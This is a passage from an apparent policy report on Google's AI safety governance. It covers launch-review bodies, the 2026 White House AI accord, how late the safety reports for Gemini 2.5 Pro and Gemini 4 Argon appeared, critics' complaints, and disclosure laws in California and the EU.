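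The number of people between a tester and the final decision also affects whether a warning gets through. If a justified warning has to pass through three people, and each passes it on 90% of the time, it will reach the top 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A second, separate route that works equally well would raise the chance of at least one warning arriving to 93%. Shah described one such route, through Dragan to Pichai, and Legg's council could provide another. There is no public information on whether anyone has used the council for that purpose.

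### What outsiders can check

The Launch Review forum approves releases, so it can presumably stop one too. Google hasn't said whether the forum decides by majority or unanimously, or whether Pichai can overrule it. He can overrule the safety team, as Shah explained, and as chief executive he could very likely overrule the forum too. The GovAI reviewer lists similar gaps in version 3.1, where Google doesn't say who is responsible for which decision, how escalation works, who can block a deployment, or what happens when teams disagree.

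Google hasn't publicly identified a launch that one of these bodies stopped. The closest thing to a visible delay was Argon's staged release, when the general public waited 13 days while Google worked on the safeguards. Gemini 3.5 Pro was delayed for months and never released, but public accounts don't attribute this to a safety review, and commercial or technical problems are a simpler explanation.

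We couldn't learn much from a count of refusals anyway. If the forum considered 20 models in a year and approved them all, the models might all have been safe, teams might have fixed problems in the models early because they expected a refusal, or the forum might be unwilling to refuse anything. It would be more useful to know how often reviewers sent a model back and what changed before they approved it. Google could publish that without helping attackers.

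Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework doesn't require anyone to write down a disagreement. Google may well keep minutes, as large companies usually do for important decisions. But it hasn't publicly promised to record an employee's objection to a release, and the people who check adherence each year may never learn of it. A written objection would also protect the reviewers, who could later show that they had considered a risk and had reasons for accepting it.

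It is just as hard to tell whether the reviewers are also responsible for shipping products. Pichai is, because he runs Google's whole business. Ibrahim's post as chief operating officer involved running the organisation that builds Gemini, while King's and Legg's titles suggest more distance from product deadlines. Nothing is public about the other jobs held by members of the Launch Review forum. Google said in 2025 that "executive reviewers with expertise in responsible AI" make launch decisions and also oversee the company's frameworks, policies and processes. If the same executives do both, they can change the rules they apply to models.

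Some overlap is useful because an executive who controls the product teams can order a fix and make it happen, whereas an independent reviewer may only be able to object. The danger is that everyone on the panel would have to explain a missed launch date to their own boss. Including at least one member who has no stake in the date and has the right to put an objection on record would keep most of the benefit while reducing that danger.

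### The case for flexible review

Google has good reasons not to specify one panel in its policy. Companies reorganise often, and a framework that named posts and committees would need revising after each change. Hassabis's move alone would have made some lists of names out of date.

Some releases also need much more scrutiny than others. Google released three Gemini 4 models to the public in just over five weeks in the autumn of 2026. If the company's most senior people had to meet about every version, they would either delay harmless updates or start approving everything without reading it. The word "appropriate" lets Google send a small update to a few specialists and a model like Argon to its top executives. It also lets Google choose reviewers who understand the particular danger, since someone who understands attacks on power grids may know little about pathogens.

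Private discussion has advantages too. A reviewer may be more willing to call a test worthless if the remark won't appear in a newspaper. Since Google accepts that its risk assessments are partly subjective, a group that can ask questions and change its mind may make better decisions than one bound by a rigid rule.

These arguments support choosing reviewers flexibly, but not keeping the choice secret after the decision. Google could state in each safety report which body accepted the remaining risk, when it did so, and whether any member objected, without naming individuals. It could also name a default body in the framework and reserve the right to replace it. Without such measures, whoever chooses the "appropriate" reviewers has considerable influence over the decision. A manager in a hurry might prefer the panel that asks fewer questions. There is no evidence that this has happened at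 Google, but nothing in the published rules would prevent it.

### What Google agreed to at the White House

On 29 September 2026, the day before Google introduced Argon, Pichai signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI). President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that administration officials met the companies in December and set dates for some of the work.

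| What each company agreed to do | Google's nearest existing arrangement | Date set in December |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Framework assessments and monitoring of agents | Announce a process for alignment controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Yearly check on adherence to the framework | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
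| Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator | Outside testers, who mostly examine models | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Give an independent committee of the board oversight of the controls and reports from the teams and auditors | AGI Futures Council, which only advises and includes managers | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The accord is voluntary. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it creates no legal requirement, sets no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Trump called it "morally binding" and "all self-regulating", as Prokerala's *Pichai backs White House AI safety accord* (2026) reported, and said his administration was considering a committee of about ten people to monitor the industry. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project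 optimism and police yourselves". The signatories did accept that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

Even so, Google agreed to more on auditors than it promises in its own framework, which says only that it "may" involve outsiders. National Law Review considers independent auditing the most interesting part because it rests on the principle that managers shouldn't be the sole judges of their own controls. Detailed government rules could quickly become outdated, while an auditor can examine whatever controls a company has at the time.

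Pichai compared the new processes to the financial controls that large corporations use. Financial auditors check a company's accounts against standards that the company didn't write, whereas the AI companies will meet to develop their own. The accord also provides for neither a common auditor nor a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The audit's scope is also narrow. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and a control can meet that standard but still be inadequate. Suppose Google has a control that closes an account after ten attempts to trick the model. An auditor could confirm that it always does so, even if a skilled attacker usually succeeds by the fifth attempt. Similarly, if Google's rule is that the "appropriate governance function" must approve a release, an auditor could confirm that some function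 had approved Argon without asking whether it was a suitable one.

Unlike outsiders, an auditor with access to the launch records could see whether the reviewers had received the full test results, whether anyone had objected, and whether the teams had made the fixes they promised.

The board committee would also be new, at least compared with what Google has described publicly. The auditors would report to it directly, so a warning could reach Alphabet's directors without going through Dragan or Pichai. Under the accord, the committee is supposed to oversee the controls and make sure the company fixes problems. It has no vote on launches, and a committee that meets a few times a year would be too slow to decide most of them. But it could ask why Google had released a model over an objection, if somebody had recorded the objection.

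Shah wants outside auditors' findings to be published, but none of the four layers requires this. Under the accord as signed, Google could hire an auditor, receive a critical report, send it to the board committee and keep it private.

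## When safety reports appeared and what critics said

Most of what outsiders know about Google's tests comes from Google's own reports. The timing of those reports matters as well as their content. If a warning comes out a month after the model does, anyone who wants to misuse the model has a month to try before a hospital or regulator can act on the warning.

The table covers the main releases from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon. Google dates some documents only by month, so two of the gaps are upper limits. A dash means that the entry doesn't apply or can't be determined from the public record.

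| Model | First outside access | General release | First model card | Fuller safety report | Gap after first access | Length or depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an "experimental" model | 17 June 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 22 days to the card, 34 to the fuller report | Six or eight pages, then 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025, for top-tier subscribers | – | 1 August 2025 | – | None | Card with a CBRN warning |
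| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025, as a preview | – | November 2025 | November 2025 | At most 12 days | Separate framework report |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026, as a preview | – | February 2026 | – | At most 9 days | Card with framework findings |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, for vetted cyber defenders | 13 October 2026 | – | October 2026 | Probably 13 days, and none after the general release | 14-page card, 217-page report |

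The first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared 22 days after the public could use the model and 62 days before its general release in June. Much of the dispute over this model depends on whether the start of public access or the general release counts as its release date.

### A launch without a report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro free to anyone on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about its safety tests that day, according to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Within days, Google had made the model available to all of its free users, a group TIME puts in the hundreds of millions.

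Nolan and Kahn (2025) report in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the company gave its first explanation on 2 April. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release, through "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later there was still no report. The spokesperson didn't answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model, although Google had given the British institute earlier generations of Gemini.

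Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, gave the news site TechCrunch a fuller reason on 3 April. She said the model had no safety report because it was an "experimental" release. She explained that Google releases such models in a limited way, collects feedback and improves them before the production launch, and that it would then publish a card describing tests it had already run.

This explanation has some merit, since a detailed report on a model that is still changing may be out of date within weeks. But it fits a release to a few thousand volunteers much better than a release to every user of a free app. Labeling the product "experimental" warns people that it may be unreliable, but doesn't reduce what a criminal can do with it.

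Google published the first model card on 16 April, for a "preview" version that PauseAI describes as essentially the same model. TIME counted eight pages, while Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, counted six. The card had little on safety tests. Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He complained that it left out important results, such as how the model had responded to attempts to get instructions for biological weapons.

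Bankston thought there were two possible explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the launch, and perhaps not even by mid-April. Or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the general release. Doshi's account supports the second explanation. A report that dated each test would have shown which was correct.

Google published the fuller document on 28 April, adding 17 pages on specific evaluations. TIME reported that it showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. Organisations with weak defences could have used that information in March.

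Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". It said it would publish a longer technical report with the final version, and a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston saw a danger in that policy because a version tuned for a special purpose, such as cybersecurity, can behave very differently from the model it came from. Google has since built several cybersecurity versions, including Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

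### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025 PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive. Press reports said it had 60 signatories, while PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63. They include members of both houses of Parliament and of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, among them Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns for digital rights. PauseAI's volunteers had emailed their own representatives to ask for signatures, so the letter is better evidence of political concern than of any separate investigation by the lawmakers.

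It accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "a troubling breach of trust". It argued that a model has been deployed once anyone on the internet can use it, whatever the company calls it. The signatories asked Google to do three things:

- define "deployment" so that it covers any publicly accessible model
- publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models
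- state for each model which governments and outside groups were testing it, and exactly when

The letter is a little unfair about the documents. It says that only a "minimal" model card appeared a month after the launch, but that thin card appeared after 22 days, and the letter doesn't mention the 17 pages that Google added 12 days later. The signatories had a stronger case when they complained that the card lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations.

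Google wasn't the only company with late or missing reports. OpenAI also took 22 days to publish one for Deep Research, its research tool, and decided not to publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI had published none for Grok 4, released in July. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's first one. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group was concerned about other companies too and had chosen Google because it was close by, with Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

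Google rejected the charge. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. The spokesperson also said that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, took part in safety checks on Google's models, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception".

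### When the British institute received the model

With that statement, Google answered a question it had left open since April, but it gave no date. Google also told TIME that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release on 25 March. The same article listed three other outside testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but not when they got the model.

The two statements are consistent if Google was referring to the June release. The institute could have tested the model in April or May, while Google was still working on the final version, and those tests would have been part of the "development process" that Google described. The tests still came too late to affect the decision to give the public access in March.

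Late testing still has some use. The institute could have found a weakness that Google then fixed before June, or even persuaded Google to withdraw the model. But someone who wanted help with a cyber attack could already use an earlier version in the first week of April. A government institute is most useful when it can raise problems before such people get access, and in this case it had no chance to.

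Neither Google nor the institute has published when the institute received the model, how long the testing took or the results. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the institute got the model a day or two months after the launch.

### Testing the charge against the words

Google had made similar promises three times. At the White House in July 2023, it and several other companies agreed to publish reports on major new models more powerful than any then available. The reports were to include safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities where it was responsible to disclose them. Google claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its rivals on common benchmarks, so it is hard to argue that the promise didn't cover that model. The G7 countries' October 2023 code of conduct also asked companies to report publicly on what their systems could do. The lawmakers relied on the third promise,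 the Seoul commitments, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced in May 2024.

Companies promised at Seoul to report their models' capabilities publicly, but the text sets no deadline, so a report published after 34 days still meets the wording. Most people would take such a promise to mean that the report comes in time to be useful. Otherwise, a company could keep the promise by publishing after it had withdrawn the model. Google could have avoided the argument by saying in 2024 that its reports might come a month or two after a public release.

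The commitments also required companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google says it did, and no public evidence contradicts this. Companies were to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so they could decide that internal tests were enough for a given launch. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the spirit of this paragraph of the commitments.

Its more serious charge concerns paragraph VIII, in which companies agreed to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing their models' risks. The words "if at all" mean that a company with no outside testers should say so. Neither Google's first card nor the April update named any outside testers, and Google did not answer reporters' direct questions about governments until late August, five months after the launch.

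This paragraph of the pledge has no deadline either, so Google could say that it did eventually explain, but that defence is weak because reporters had been asking since April and the answer took one sentence. Secrecy doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since Google named the testers once the letter was about to appear. PauseAI was right on this point. Its complaint about late reporting is also fair, because people had reason to expect earlier reports, but it doesn't show that Google violated the wording of the pledge.

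### What Google changed after the letter

Google had begun to publish faster before the lawmakers sent their letter. It released the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think four weeks earlier, on the day subscribers got the model. That card included the warning about CBRN risks, Google's least favorable finding.

With Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between a flagship model's release and its safety report fell from 34 days to at most 12. Google also published a Frontier Safety Framework report, separate from the model card, that included summaries of the outside tests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a few months later, Google put its framework findings in the model card.

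The three demands give a rough measure of progress by the time of Argon.

Version 3.0 of the framework requires approval of a dangerous model's remaining risk before any external release, where previously it was required before general availability. Version 3.0 came out less than a month after the letter, which is probably too soon for the letter to have caused the change. Version 3.1 exempts small releases to trusted testers from the full assessment, but a release to hundreds of millions of free users wouldn't qualify. Under the current rules, calling a model "experimental" wouldn't postpone the assessment.

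Those rules apply to the assessment but not to the report on it. Google gave no timetable for publication in its reply to the letter. It has improved its practice but has not committed to a date.

Google now names the groups that tested its major models, but it still doesn't say when each group started or how long it had. Kidron had asked for both the testers' identities and the timeline. The British institute, for example, had "early access" to Gemini 3, but Google hasn't said for how long.

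### Whether Argon's report came before its release

Google announced Argon on 30 September 2026, in a post by Kavukcuoglu that described the model as "rolling out soon". Vetted defenders in the Fairwind Program got access first. Google promised everyone else access "as soon as possible" but gave no date, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. Mynavi News' *Google、「Gemini 4 Argon」を一般公開* (2026) confirms that the wider release came on 13 October, US time.

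Even then, Argon's release was narrower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Google offered it to paying developers and businesses and to subscribers on its Pro and Ultra plans. The cheaper plan costs $20 a month in the United States, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*.

The cover of Google's 217-page safety report is dated only "October 2026". The best clue to the day is the company's post about Argon's safety, by Dragan and Popa, which is time-stamped 18:00 UTC on 13 October. The rollout had started by then, as Exame's *Google libera 'Gemini 4 Argon', modelo de IA mais avançado da empresa* (2026) reported it at 16:19 UTC that day.

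These times don't show whether the report came out before or after the model, because Google could have put the document online before the post that introduced it. Google probably published the model and the report on the same day, which would shorten the delay by about a month compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

If the date on the report's cover is right, the defenders who got Argon on 30 September had it before the published version of the report existed. Some ordinary companies also tried the model early, including the consultancy Deloitte and the legal-information company LexisNexis, according to CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses*. Vals, a benchmarking company, had Argon at the top of its index on 12 October, so the public could read about how well Argon did financial work at least a day before Google's post on its safety.

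A 13-day delay for selected, vetted organisations is much less worrying than a 34-day delay for everyone. Google could also brief those organisations privately. But they received a version without cyber guardrails, so they needed the test results more than later customers did.

The Argon report came out the same day as the model, so customers were already using the model before anyone outside Google could raise an objection. At two minutes a page, the report takes more than seven hours to read, and an expert would need days to check its reasoning. Publishing it a week before the general release would have given critics time to comment. This would have caused Google little difficulty, because it was already waiting 13 days to adjust its safeguards.

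### Grades, and what a long report can leave out

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. Google DeepMind received a D+ in December 2024, a C− in July 2025 and a C in December 2025. The grade covers six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing, so it reflects more than transparency.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, measures only disclosure. It scores companies on 100 indicators, and Google's score fell from 47 in May 2024 to 41 in December 2025. The later score was close to the average for the 13 companies in that edition. The researchers revised the indicators between the two editions, so part of the fall may be due to stricter indicators.

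The two indexes moved in opposite directions because they measure different things. Many of the Stanford indicators concern the data, computing power and labour behind a model, or how people use it afterwards. A company could publish an excellent account of its cyber tests and gain few points. These grades also came out before the Argon report, which would probably have helped Google more in the first index than in the second.

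The Argon report is nearly 13 times as long as the 17 pages on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This slightly overstates the increase in frontier safety reporting, because the Argon report also covers everyday problems such as invented facts, but its frontier safety chapter alone runs from page 13 to at least page 92. Google said it had expanded its reporting because frontier models were advancing quickly and their risks called for more transparency and accountability.

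Mowshowitz welcomed the length but thought the report often focused on the wrong details and gave scores he couldn't interpret. A longer report doesn't necessarily make scores easier to interpret. Suppose a report spends five pages describing 50 dangerous tasks and then says that the model completed 30 of them. Readers would learn more from knowing what score would have worried the company than from the five pages. With only 50 tasks, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, so the model may already have passed an alert threshold of 70% but would be well short of one set at 90%.

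Google has left out that number before, in Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on AI research. It has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but those reasons apply much less to the threshold, the number of attempts, or the previous model's score on the same test. Publishing these would add only a page or two to the report.

A short report can also be enough for some readers. A hospital's head of security mainly needs to know whether the model can help attackers more than the last one could, and the 14-page card may serve her better than the full report. The full report is for people who want to check whether the card's conclusions follow from the evidence, and they need the scores explained.

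### What the law now requires

Since the Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute, California has begun to regulate when developers publish safety reports. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers such as Google must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A model card can serve as the report if it contains all this.

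The law addresses most of the lawmakers' complaints. It makes no exception for models that a company labels experimental. If it had applied in March 2025, Google would have had to publish its assessment on the day of the launch instead of 34 days later, and to describe outsiders' role in it. Developers may still remove trade secrets and details that would endanger the public. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for Google, but a public finding that it had broken the law could hurt it more.

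Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Argon's staged release could count as either use or evaluation, because the defenders received the model to find and repair flaws in real software, while Google used feedback from the first users to refine its safeguards. If the release was a deployment, a report containing the required summaries was due on 30 September. A document that appeared only in October would have been late, unless Google had already published the same information elsewhere.

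A deadline tied to launch day could take time away from testing, because safety staff already work under pressure from release dates and would have to write a long report in the same weeks. An extra month might produce better reports. California reduces the problem by asking for summaries, which a company should be able to write quickly once it has finished its assessment. A company that can't summarise its results on launch day may not have finished assessing the model.

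The European Union's code of practice puts more weight on informing the regulator. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on a model's systemic risks by the time it puts the model on the European market. In some cases it can send an interim version first and complete it within 15 working days. Signatories must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the code sets no deadline for it. European officials could therefore have a full report on a Gemini model at launch, before the public has a summary.
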